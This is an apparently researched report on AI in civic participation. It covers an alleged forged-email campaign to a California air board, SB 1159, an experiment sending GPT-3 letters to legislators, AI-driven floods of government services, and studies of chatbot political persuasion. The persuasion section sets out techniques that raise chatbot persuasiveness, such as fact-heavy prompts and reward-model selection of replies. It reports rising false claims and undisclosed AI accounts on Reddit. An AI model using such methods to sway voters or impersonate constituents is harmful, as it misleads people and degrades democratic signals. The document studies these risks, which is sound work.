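Hayley Smith, who broke the story for the Los Angeles Times, wrote that a platform "powered by artificial intelligence" had generated the emails, and that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's website advertised AI assistance for writing custom letters, but the company did not respond to her questions.

Other people soon dropped the qualification. Associations of California's cities and counties told state senators that a consultant had "used AI tools to generate twenty thousand emails". They also said that "many" of the people the district contacted had been unaware of the emails, when the number was three. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill that followed, prints their letter without correcting it.

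By mid-March, Clevinger had denied to the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, but he confirmed to Takemura that the company offers clients AI that personalises messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told her he was "highly skeptical" of the denial.

Clevinger's earlier boasts give some grounds for doubt. In the sponsored interview, he had contrasted CiviClick with platforms that push form letters, and said his company used "personalized 1-to-1 messages" and "individual storytelling at a uniquely granular level". Doing that 20,000 times by hand would be extraordinary, but it would not necessarily take an LLM. The fake net neutrality comments of 2017 varied their wording with interchangeable phrases, and a web form can ask supporters to add a sentence about their own heating bills. Clevinger also had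 a commercial reason to exaggerate how personal the messages were when he was advertising, and a reason to play down AI once reporters were asking about fraud.

The district examined the emails' language and metadata (technical details such as the sending address) and did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. A company that sells AI writing tools ran the campaign, but there is no public proof that it used them in this campaign, so the question remains open.

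Whether the residents had consented matters more to the board than what role AI played. AI could have made forgeries cheaper, but the hardest thing for the campaign to get was probably its list of half a million people.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Evan George, who works at an environmental law centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, watched the meeting online and wrote about it in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026). Many board members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, a Yorba Linda politician who voted no, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". George pointed out that some of the emails Rodriguez received may not have come from his constituents.

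That is suggestive, but Rodriguez could have heard the same complaint at a public meeting or on the phone. Many of the people who spoke to the board in June also opposed the rules, and George thought all the speakers were real.

Klink has given two accounts of how much the emails mattered. In the sponsored interview, he said CiviClick's work had made "the ultimate difference". When the Los Angeles Times asked about the campaign, he called it "an important part of a larger outreach effort" that had brought almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups into opposition. A consultant has an obvious reason to emphasize the campaign's effect to potential clients and play it down to an investigative reporter.

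Opposition from local governments may have influenced the board more than the emails did. SoCalGas and its allies had urged mayors and other officials to write, testify and pass resolutions against the rules. Several board members hold local office themselves and would find it hard to dismiss a neighbouring mayor's objection as spam.

In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, also warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. In 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, so a cautious board member could expect a long and expensive case. The threat was credible, since the administration sued two other Californian cities over their gas bans in January 2026.

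Cost alone may have persuaded some members. Opponents at the meeting worried about paying to upgrade their homes and about the strain on the electricity grid. Some also wrongly believed that the rules would force them to give up gas, which suggests the wider campaign had reached people who then spoke sincerely for themselves.

Clevinger said "we won by one vote". The count was 7 to 5, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie. The emails could therefore have been decisive even if they swayed only one member, and the same is true of the lawsuit threat and the mayors' resolutions. The emails probably contributed, but there is no good evidence that the rules would have passed without them. Establishing that would require knowing how the seven opponents intended to vote before the emails arrived.

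### California's SB 1159

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its story. The Senate passed the bill 38–0 and the Assembly passed it 74–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September, and it should take effect in January 2027.

The law amends seven statutes on public records, open meetings, state rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning. These statutes give rights to a "person", a "member of the public" or an "interested person". The new text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from these terms. Companies and associations still count as persons. Agencies may use certain AI detection tools to check what they receive.

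The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its bill analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), that no agency currently treats AI systems as people, so the bill's effect was "not entirely clear". Cabaldon had acknowledged to a colleague at an earlier Senate hearing that "there's nothing to enforce in the bill", Citizen Portal reported.

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, and the First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, were more worried about the bill's side effects. Oakland Privacy objected that officials would have to decide, without clear criteria, which comments came from humans. Officials would probably have to intrude on people's privacy to do this accurately. The group pointed out that Californians can comment at local meetings under an alias. It also argued that bulk emails can be honest or fraudulent with or without AI. The First Amendment Coalition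 feared that a city could avoid an awkward records request by declaring that the requester was an AI. Reporters and researchers often send one request to many agencies, and the coalition thought the bill might deter them from using AI to do it.

The committee responded with two amendments in June. One protects people who use AI for their own dealings with government, including people with disabilities who rely on assistive technology, but only if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The other forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a real person submitted something to an agency or appeared before it.

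The first amendment protects ordinary citizens who ask a chatbot for help with a letter. It gives less protection to the First Amendment Coalition's researcher, because nobody defined ordinary participation, and an AI-assisted request to 400 cities might exceed it. The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the law's preamble, which cites AI-written planning objections in the United Kingdom as proof of the threat. The British service, Objector, searches a planning application for grounds to object and drafts the letter. A couple in Kent designed it after spending hundreds of hours fighting one application. The amendment would protect a Californian who used such a tool to oppose a building next door.

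SB 1159 would probably not have stopped the South Coast campaign. If Klink was right that these were "real emails from real voters", it would have allowed them, even if AI wrote every word. Each resident would have sent only one or two emails, and the bill limits the volume of a person's own participation, not that of the campaign that recruited her. Consultants can still sell campaigns like Klink's, although Cabaldon said when promoting the bill that "public comment is not for sale in California" (Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon, *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*).

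If CiviClick used people's names without their consent but, as Clevinger says, without AI, the new prohibition would not apply either, because it covers only false representation by means of AI. Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud or identity theft.

The prohibition clearly applies only if someone used AI to produce forged emails and knew that they were forged. That knowledge could be hard to prove when a client hires a consultant, the consultant hires a platform, and the platform relies on a database of people who once gave some form of consent. The section also sets no penalty.

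The detection tools would not have helped much either. SB 1159 refers to tools that large AI companies must provide under an earlier California law, and the committee's analysis describes these as checking audio, images and video, but the South Coast campaign sent text. Cabaldon acknowledged at the Senate hearing that text is harder to verify.

### Checking who sent a comment

Checking whether the named person approved a message would address the deception more directly than trying to detect AI. The district told Planning Magazine that it was considering human verification for every submission, and Nastri has mentioned a secure online portal. A test that only distinguishes people from programs would not stop an employee from submitting forged comments by hand.

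Nader Afzalan, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests asking commenters for a ZIP code, or for a fact that shows their interest in the issue, such as whether they cycle regularly when the subject is bike lanes. Agencies could also check people's identities before letting them comment anonymously. Kelly Hickler, a planner who has written guidance on online comments, favours ZIP codes because they are easy to give and reveal little. But asking for one would do little to stop a campaign that already has voters' names and addresses.

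A better check would be for the agency to email each named person a copy of the comment when it arrived, with a link to approve it. This would probably have exposed the problem in North Carolina, where constituents learned of the messages only because commissioners replied. This check would fail if the campaign supplied false email addresses, so an agency would still need to telephone or write to a sample of people.

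Any such check will lose some genuine comments. If the district had counted only people who answered its inquiry, it would have discarded 167 of the 172 emails, and many of those may have been honest. A prompt confirmation request should get more replies than an inquiry from an unfamiliar cybersecurity team, but some people will miss the message or distrust the link. A board could reduce this loss by accepting every comment and reporting the confirmed ones separately, which would also let people use an alias.

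Hickler worries that people will not comment if an agency asks for too much information or might leak it. Online comments let people take part in local government who could not sit through an evening meeting, such as carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. An extra step would burden them more than it would a consultant with a budget and six months to prepare.

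## AI-written letters to state legislators

Regulators usually publish the comments they receive, so outsiders can look for false ones. Legislators' mail is private, which makes it much harder to learn how much of it is false or whether staff notice. The Cornell political scientists Kreps and Kriner studied this by sending legislators false letters. They ran their experiment in 2020 using GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the same scale with a later model.

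### The Cornell experiment

Kreps and Kriner chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates from a student-run political society wrote letters on each, some from the left and some from the right. The researchers gave GPT-3 twelve sample letters, one for each issue and side, and had it write 100 new letters for each, or 1,200 in all, according to Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*.

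The researchers invented the senders by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reports that they called about 30 legislators' offices in seven states to ask how much email arrived each week, so their own messages would not look like spam. A program then emailed each legislator every other day, sending a letter written by either a student or GPT-3. About 7,100 state legislators received 32,398 emails, or four to five each.

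Legislators' offices replied to 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. If the emails were evenly split, that is roughly 2,800 replies against 2,500. The gap of 1.9 percentage points is probably not due to chance, but it is small. GPT-3's letters got about nine replies for every ten that the students' letters got.

The results varied by issue. Kreps and Kriner's Brookings article, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, reports almost identical reply rates for gun control and health policy. GPT-3's letters did better than the students' on education, though the difference could be due to chance, and about four points worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. The gun control result is odd because GPT-3 had particular trouble keeping its right-wing letters on guns consistent. If those letters still got as many replies as the students', some offices were probably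 not reading closely.

Some legislators answered warmly. One thanked "Margaret", a supposed 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, for supporting access to reproductive health care. Another asked "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father, whether Rebecca was really the sender's name, but still agreed with the letter's view on guns and asked to meet.

Journalists also had trouble telling the letters apart. Brookings prints the openings of two letters on gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* prints the same two passages with the attributions swapped. The Brookings version is presumably correct, since it comes from the researchers.

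### Replies and influence

Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office had found a letter credible, since a busy legislator would be unlikely to answer a letter that was obviously machine-written. Other researchers have also used reply rates to look for discrimination, by writing to legislators under names that suggest different ethnic groups.

The method is good for comparing two kinds of letter, but less useful for testing whether offices can spot an invented constituent. The students' letters were also false, since the students did not live in all 7,100 districts. The experiment established that GPT-3 could impersonate a voter almost as well as a politically active Cornell student could. An office that answered only people it could find on the electoral roll would have ignored both kinds of letter.

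The lack of a reply is also hard to interpret. More than four-fifths of the letters of each kind got no reply, and an office may ignore a letter because it looks fake, the sender gives no local address, or nobody has time to answer.

A reply commits a legislator to nothing, and the researchers did not measure votes, bills or speeches. But a letter can matter even if it gets no reply. A former congressman from New York wrote in The New Republic that his briefing memos usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls on the next vote. A false letter counted in such a tally might do more harm than one that only got a polite answer. He recalled that his staff could spot automated mail fairly easily, but he had left Congress years before LLMs could write each message differently.

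After the experiment, the researchers told the legislators what they had done, and several explained what had made them suspicious. Some disregarded any email that did not identify the sender as a constituent. Others represented districts so small that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. One, from a less affluent district, said that constituents there "write like they talk", so formal letters seemed to come from elsewhere.

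These clues are much weaker now. A current model can look up a district's closed hospital or disputed road, imitate casual writing, and check its own letters for inconsistencies, such as a single father named Rebecca. John Kaehny, who runs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, told Gothamist that a malicious sender could take names from a voter or marketing database instead of inventing them. The disadvantage of AI-written letters is therefore probably smaller than 1.9 points today, although only a new experiment could confirm this.

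### The complaint about legislators' time

A new experiment would raise the same ethical problem. Daniel Linville, who chairs the technology committee of West Virginia's House of Delegates, objected that he and his colleagues had spent time on constituents who did not exist. The radio host Erick Erickson took up the complaint in September 2023 and wrongly described all the letters as AI-generated, but Linville's objection applies whether a person or an AI wrote them. Many state legislators have other jobs and share a few staff or have none, so time spent on a false letter reduces someone's free time or the time available for real constituents.

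The replies took a nontrivial amount of time overall. There were about 5,300, and at an assumed ten minutes each they would have taken nearly 900 hours, or less than eight minutes for each of the 7,100 legislators. Cornell had put the design through an additional ethics review, and advance warning would have spoiled the test, because legislators who expected false letters would have looked for them. Linville also said that he could not get the researchers to answer his questions afterwards, which is harder to excuse.

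### The effort signal

The experiment matters because legislators learn things from mail that they do not learn elsewhere. A poll can show what most people think of a bill, but many of them will have forgotten the bill by the next day. Kreps and Kriner argue that letters have traditionally shown which issues people care about, because writing takes effort. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator behind California's SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that the system relies on "some friction, some effort", and asked how he could know what matters to the public once AI reduces effort to zero.

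Suppose a legislator has 100,000 constituents and wants to know how many care strongly about a bill. The answer is either 2,000 (2%) or 500 (0.5%). One in twenty of those who care strongly will write a letter, and nobody else will, so the legislator receives about 100 letters in the first case and 25 in the second. Chance might move these numbers by ten or twenty, but the legislator can still tell the cases apart.

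Now add an organiser who may send any number of convincing letters from 0 to 2,000, with each number equally likely.

| | Genuine letters | Possible total with the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2% care strongly | 100 | 100 to 2,100 |
| 0.5% care strongly | 25 | 25 to 2,025 |

Any total from 100 to 2,025 is just as likely with 25 genuine letters as with 100, so the legislator can't use it to tell which is true. For instance, 600 letters could be 100 genuine and 500 false, or 25 genuine and 575 false. The legislator could tell only if the total were below 100 or above 2,025, and the chance of that is 75 in 2,001, or less than 4%.

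Genuine writers lose their influence because false letters are possible, even if the organiser sends none. If 100 real constituents write, the legislator still cannot rule out that only 25 of the letters are genuine and the other 75 are false.

When organisers sent copies of one text, staff could set them aside and count the rest, which brought the total back to 100 or 25. The signal fails only when false letters are hard to tell from real ones, and an LLM makes such letters easy to write.

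### Honest floods

The signal can weaken even if nobody lies. Suppose that another 10,000 of the constituents care slightly about the bill. They would never have spent an hour on a letter, but with a chatbot it takes a minute, and one in twenty of them now writes. The legislator receives 600 letters if strong concern is high and 525 if it is low. The legislator could still tell the two cases apart by knowing that 500 letters came from people with a slight interest. But if this group could just as easily number 8,000 or 12,000, it could send anywhere from 400 to 600 letters, and the legislator could again not detect the difference of 75.

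*AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, lists 50 activities in which effort used to limit or sort what people sent. The list includes letters to elected officials, public comments and testimony at hearings, along with insurance claims and dating-app messages. The quality of the evidence varies by entry, and Narayanan marks the claims that are unverified or come from interested parties.

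The best evidence in the catalogue that a signal has lost its value comes from job applications. Cui, Dias and Ye, at Yale University, studied 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Applicants who used an AI writing tool raised their chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%. But the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%. Employers gave more weight to applicants' previous work.

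Each applicant had good reason to use the tool, but their combined use made tailored letters less informative. Something similar could happen to letters to legislators, though nobody seems to have measured it. Legislators also have no equivalent of a work history for judging a stranger, and might pay more attention to people their office already knows.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which requests to a public service had become more numerous or more complex and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. In 87% of the cases, people used LLMs to write text and did the rest by hand. Most senders were ordinary people acting in good faith, although a few organised campaigns tried to swamp a service. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed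 a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have measured how much of any increase AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. The same caution applies to complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles disputes with banks and other financial companies. These grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026). Complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 to just over 7,000 in the same period. Neither figure shows how many people used AI or would have complained without it.

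In 2026, the operators of a Sydney go-kart track whose lease was under threat asked for support on social media. Their followers, with help from AI, sent the city council 3,682 submissions on a planning application, compared with a previous record of 800. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* quotes the operators' boast that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. That averages about 94 words per submission, so the burden came from the number of people writing, not the length of their submissions.

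Objector, the British planning-objection service, creates a different problem. The neighbour who uses it is real and may have a sound objection, but the planning officer can no longer tell from a long, well-researched letter whether the writer spent a month on it or ten minutes.

### Participation gained and information lost

Sanders and Schneier are also hopeful about AI. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, they argue that very little information now passes between people and their representatives, and that AI could carry more of it. Easier access tends to bring in more people. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting municipal services that increased reports by 33% without LLMs.

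Even before LLMs, the effort of writing a letter was also a biased signal of concern, because it depends on education, spare time and fluency in English. A retired solicitor with a mild opinion may write every month, while a night-shift cleaner who cares a great deal may never write. An LLM helps the cleaner more, and a legislator who then hears from both has a better idea of who lives in the district.

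However, a letter that anyone can send in a minute is weak evidence of how much its sender cares. How much this matters depends on the letter's purpose. If a constituent wants help with a refused benefit, the office needs only the facts of her case, so a clear AI-drafted account is an improvement. If she wants the legislator to vote against a bill, the office may be counting letters to judge the strength of feeling, and that count has become much less reliable. The hopeful reading is therefore stronger for requests for help than for opinions on bills.

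### Mail to Parliament and Congress

MPs' offices in the UK receive both kinds of letter and must pick out the first kind from the second. In *The Slop Gap*, Claudia Davey (2026) describes 18 months in one such office, where campaign emails took up more and more of the staff's time. Constituents could send one in under a minute by clicking a button or pasting in text, while the office needed hours to answer a campaign, even with a bulk reply. One staff member told her that about half of the emails to their office contained AI text. In a 2026 survey, MPs' staff estimated that the volume of email had doubled in a year, and 64% were struggling to meet the demands of the job, up from less than half.

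These are impressions, and AI is only part of the explanation. Email replaced most post long before ChatGPT. Westminster received almost five million items of post in 2005 and just over 1.2 million in 2019, PoliticsHome reports. Click-to-send campaigns do not need an LLM, nor do the false messages that sometimes come with them. New York state lawmakers reported hundreds or thousands of form emails from an Uber-funded group that wanted changes to car insurance, apparently including some in the names of dead people. Streetsblog's *Talk About Insurance Fraud!* does not suggest that AI wrote them.

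Politicians also make claims about their inboxes that they cannot easily prove. In November 2025, Chi Onwurah complained in the House of Commons that "Russian and Chinese bots" and lobbyists' spam were flooding her inbox. According to Westminster Brief's *Technology*, an MP answering for the House's administration agreed that unwanted email was a known problem and said nobody had an easy solution yet. Neither MP offered evidence about who had sent the emails.

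The clearest evidence of AI use in correspondence with the US Congress comes from the offices that receive it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that lawmakers and staff use AI to sort constituents' letters, write speeches and draft amendments. A staff member of Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. One chatbot may now write a constituent's letter and another may summarise it for the congressional office, without anyone reading it in full.

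Davey argues that MPs should use AI to answer mass campaigns so that staff have time for people who need help. But almost half of respondents in one poll she cites opposed any use of AI by MPs, and constituents complain about generic replies even when they sent a generic email.

### What legislators can do instead

The quickest response is to make writing to legislators harder again. By 2007, some congressional offices required people to solve a maths puzzle before sending an email. Roll Call's *Congress Needs to Get With the Times on Communication* (2007) called the puzzles "bizarre and ineffective", and an AI model would now solve them instantly. Mike Reader, the MP for Northampton South, told PoliticsHome he had heard of Conservative MPs who answer only posted letters. Requiring posted letters does restore some effort, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that added friction disproportionately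 deters people who are poorer, less digitally literate or otherwise vulnerable.

Verifying constituents would work better against fraud. If every letter had to come from a confirmed resident, and each resident counted once, the organiser in the example could not invent 2,000 people. Verification would not stop the 500 letters from real people with a slight interest, because it doesn't measure how much they care.

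A legislator could check a sample of the mail by telephone. Suppose 1,100 letters arrive, of which either 100 or 25 are genuine. If people answer, calls to 110 randomly chosen supposed senders should find about ten genuine ones in the first case and two or three in the second. The caller can also ask how the bill would affect them, which someone who sent a letter with one click may struggle to explain. An office with any staff could do this in a day or two and recover much of the information about constituents' views that the letter count no longer provides.

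Legislators can use opinion polls to measure constituents' views without relying on letters. A random survey of 1,000 constituents would find about 20 who care strongly about a bill if the true share is 2%, and about five if it is 0.5%. However, few state legislators can afford a poll for every bill. Poll answers are also weaker evidence of strong feeling than letters were before AI could write them, because telling an interviewer that one cares strongly takes no effort.

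RadicalxChange has proposed that five to ten volunteer offices in Congress try software that looks for positions shared by otherwise opposed groups. Ten thousand letters with the same message would then count as one view from one group. This would reduce the influence of mass identical letters, but an LLM can just as easily write different letters as a farmer, a nurse and a student. To catch these, the proposal still relies on checking where messages come from. Legislators would also learn more about the range of opinion than about its strength.

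Meetings remain the best way for legislators to judge effort, because a constituent who gives up an evening has shown some concern. But they also favour people with free evenings, and an organised group can fill a hall. If AI-written letters lead legislators to trust meetings more and mail less, professional lobbyists will benefit even if they don't send such letters themselves.

Inviting people at random reduces that advantage. The political scientist Michael Neblo (2025) told a House committee about nineteen years of experiments with "deliberative town halls", in which members of Congress discuss an issue with a broad sample of their constituents. An invited resident may have no strong opinion beforehand, so these meetings measure what people think after discussion better than how much they cared at the start. The meetings also take up members' own time, and a legislature votes on far more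 bills than its members could discuss this way.

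## The 2025 trials of political persuasion by chatbots

To win votes, a campaign has to change far more minds than a lobbyist does, and a chatbot could try to do this by arguing with people one at a time. On 4 December 2025, Science and Nature each published a study of how well this works. In both studies, a few minutes of conversation moved political opinions, sometimes by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. But the researchers paid volunteers to talk to the chatbots, and much of the debate since has been about what would happen without payment.

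### How researchers measure persuasion

A persuasion effect is the average change in opinion that a message causes. Researchers typically ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a control group, and then ask again. If the conversation group ends with an average rating of 56 and the control group with 50, the effect is 6 points. The control group is necessary because answers also change for other reasons, such as a news story or the experience of answering the same question twice.

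An average shift of 3 points on such a scale could mean that 3 people in 100 went from complete disagreement to complete agreement, or that all 100 became slightly more favourable and nobody changed sides. Some studies therefore compare the share of people in each group who support a policy, which is closer to what a vote measures.

### The British trial

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe the larger of the two studies in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs, which argued for one of 707 positions on political issues. Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

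The average effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then tested what made a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect without it (points) | Added by it (points) |
|---|---|---|
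| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

More computing power was the least dependable way to make a model more persuasive. It helped among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but the researchers found no reliable relationship among models that companies had trained themselves. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The difference came from their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves.

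The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidates and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A propagandist with modest computing resources could do the same, and no AI company could refuse the request.

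Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings at 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

### Why facts persuaded and accuracy fell

The researchers gave the chatbots eight sets of instructions, including a basic one simply to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

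Instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to produce larger effects, with each additional claim associated with another 0.3 points. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. The Nature study provides some experimental support for a causal link. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot in that study became much less persuasive when researchers stopped it from using facts.

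Many of the claims were wrong, particularly when the chatbot made a lot of them. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one of the experiments, the same instruction lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, from 70% to 56%. The test was fairly lenient, since an LLM with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100 and anything above 50 counted as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims.

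David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a chatbot made to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. The falsehoods would then be a side effect of persuasion, and one experiment supports that view. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large version of Llama to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

A campaign would therefore gain little by telling its chatbot to lie, but it could still misinform many people. The average chatbot in the British trial made 5.6 claims per conversation, and about one of them (16%) was inaccurate. The most persuasive settings produced 22.5 claims, of which nearly seven (30%) were inaccurate. Even a chatbot that made only accurate claims could mislead people by leaving out the other side's evidence, as Rand told Waldron.

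### Personalisation

Much of the concern about AI persuasion centres on personalisation, or microtargeting, in which a campaign adapts its message to what it knows about each person. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica made it famous with its claims about the American election and the Brexit referendum in 2016. LLMs make microtargeting much cheaper because nobody has to write the separate versions.

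Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring a chatbot's replies to each person. They told the chatbot what the person thought about the issue and why, trained it on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used the same information to choose between replies. Tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The sample was large enough to show that this gain was real, but asking the chatbot to use facts produced a much larger gain.

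Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, noted that researchers dispute how much people's responses differ, although most accept that microtargeting works. The small gain from personalisation in Britain suggests that a good argument for one person is usually a good argument for another. In the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages. This conflicts with the British trial, whose finding on conversation is probably more reliable because the trial was much larger.

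These experiments tested what a chatbot should say to someone already talking to it. Sanders and Schneier were more concerned with whom to approach, and a campaign might well gain more by finding undecided voters than by tailoring its wording to each one.

### The American, Canadian and Polish elections

For the Nature study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They exchanged three rounds of messages with it, which took about six minutes.

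The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbots had much less effect on people who already supported the candidate being promoted.

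The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' elections in 2025, and the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued over a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One likely reason for the smaller shifts in the presidential race is that few Americans had much left to learn about Trump or Harris by late summer 2024.

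The study also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. About one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched, and about one in 25 in the United States, Rand told AFP in The Star's *Studies* (2025). He cautioned that intentions are not votes. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who wrote a commentary on the studies, emphasized how few Americans changed their plans. She said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate, but "doesn't change your view of your own candidate."

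About a third of the American effect remained after a month. That is unusually durable for an experiment of this kind, but a conversation in September would still have lost most of its effect by polling day in November.

The chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. According to Rand, this is because LLMs reproduce patterns in their training data, and right-leaning content on the internet tends to be less accurate.

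### Newer models and expert opponents

The models in these trials are now old, and later ones are better at persuasion. In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, conversations with chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The instruction to use facts did not make every model more persuasive. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13, so the British finding about prompts may not apply to all newer models.

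*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

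The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers made an AI system write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. This is better evidence that the amount of information matters than the earlier correlation, but the test changed both length and speed, so it can't separate their effects.

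It also helps explain why the training did so little for the debaters. They learned to make about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, which would raise persuasiveness by only half a point at the rate found in the earlier British trial. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could have been due to chance. Arguing by text message may also have put them at a disadvantage, since debating is mainly a spoken skill.

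Most of these studies measure the opinions people report. In the final experiment, AI systems competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children, and were more than three times as effective. This result makes it harder to dismiss the opinion shifts as politeness towards the experimenter, although people still had to take part in a conversation to be persuaded.

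### From a paid participant to an electorate

Besides guaranteeing exposure, a survey experiment encourages people to pay attention and usually measures their opinions within minutes, before they have heard from the other side. Voters at home can close the window, forget the argument or see a rival's advertisement an hour later. The people who take paid surveys may also be more willing than most to discuss politics with a chatbot. (An experiment with undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit avoided paid volunteers, at a considerable ethical cost.)

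Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how large the difference might be. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how the effect of a video in their survey would compare with its effect as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

Reach matters even more than this discount. Suppose that a campaign invites 1,000,000 voters to talk to its chatbot, 1% agree, and the conversation produces 3 additional supporters for every 100 people who have it:

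1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 300

If half the effect lasts until the election, 150 people will still have changed their minds, and if a third lasts, 100 will. Even if all 300 switched from one candidate to the other and voted, they could overturn only a lead of less than 600 votes. The figure of 300 may also be too high, because a 3-point shift on an opinion scale might produce fewer than three new supporters per 100 people.

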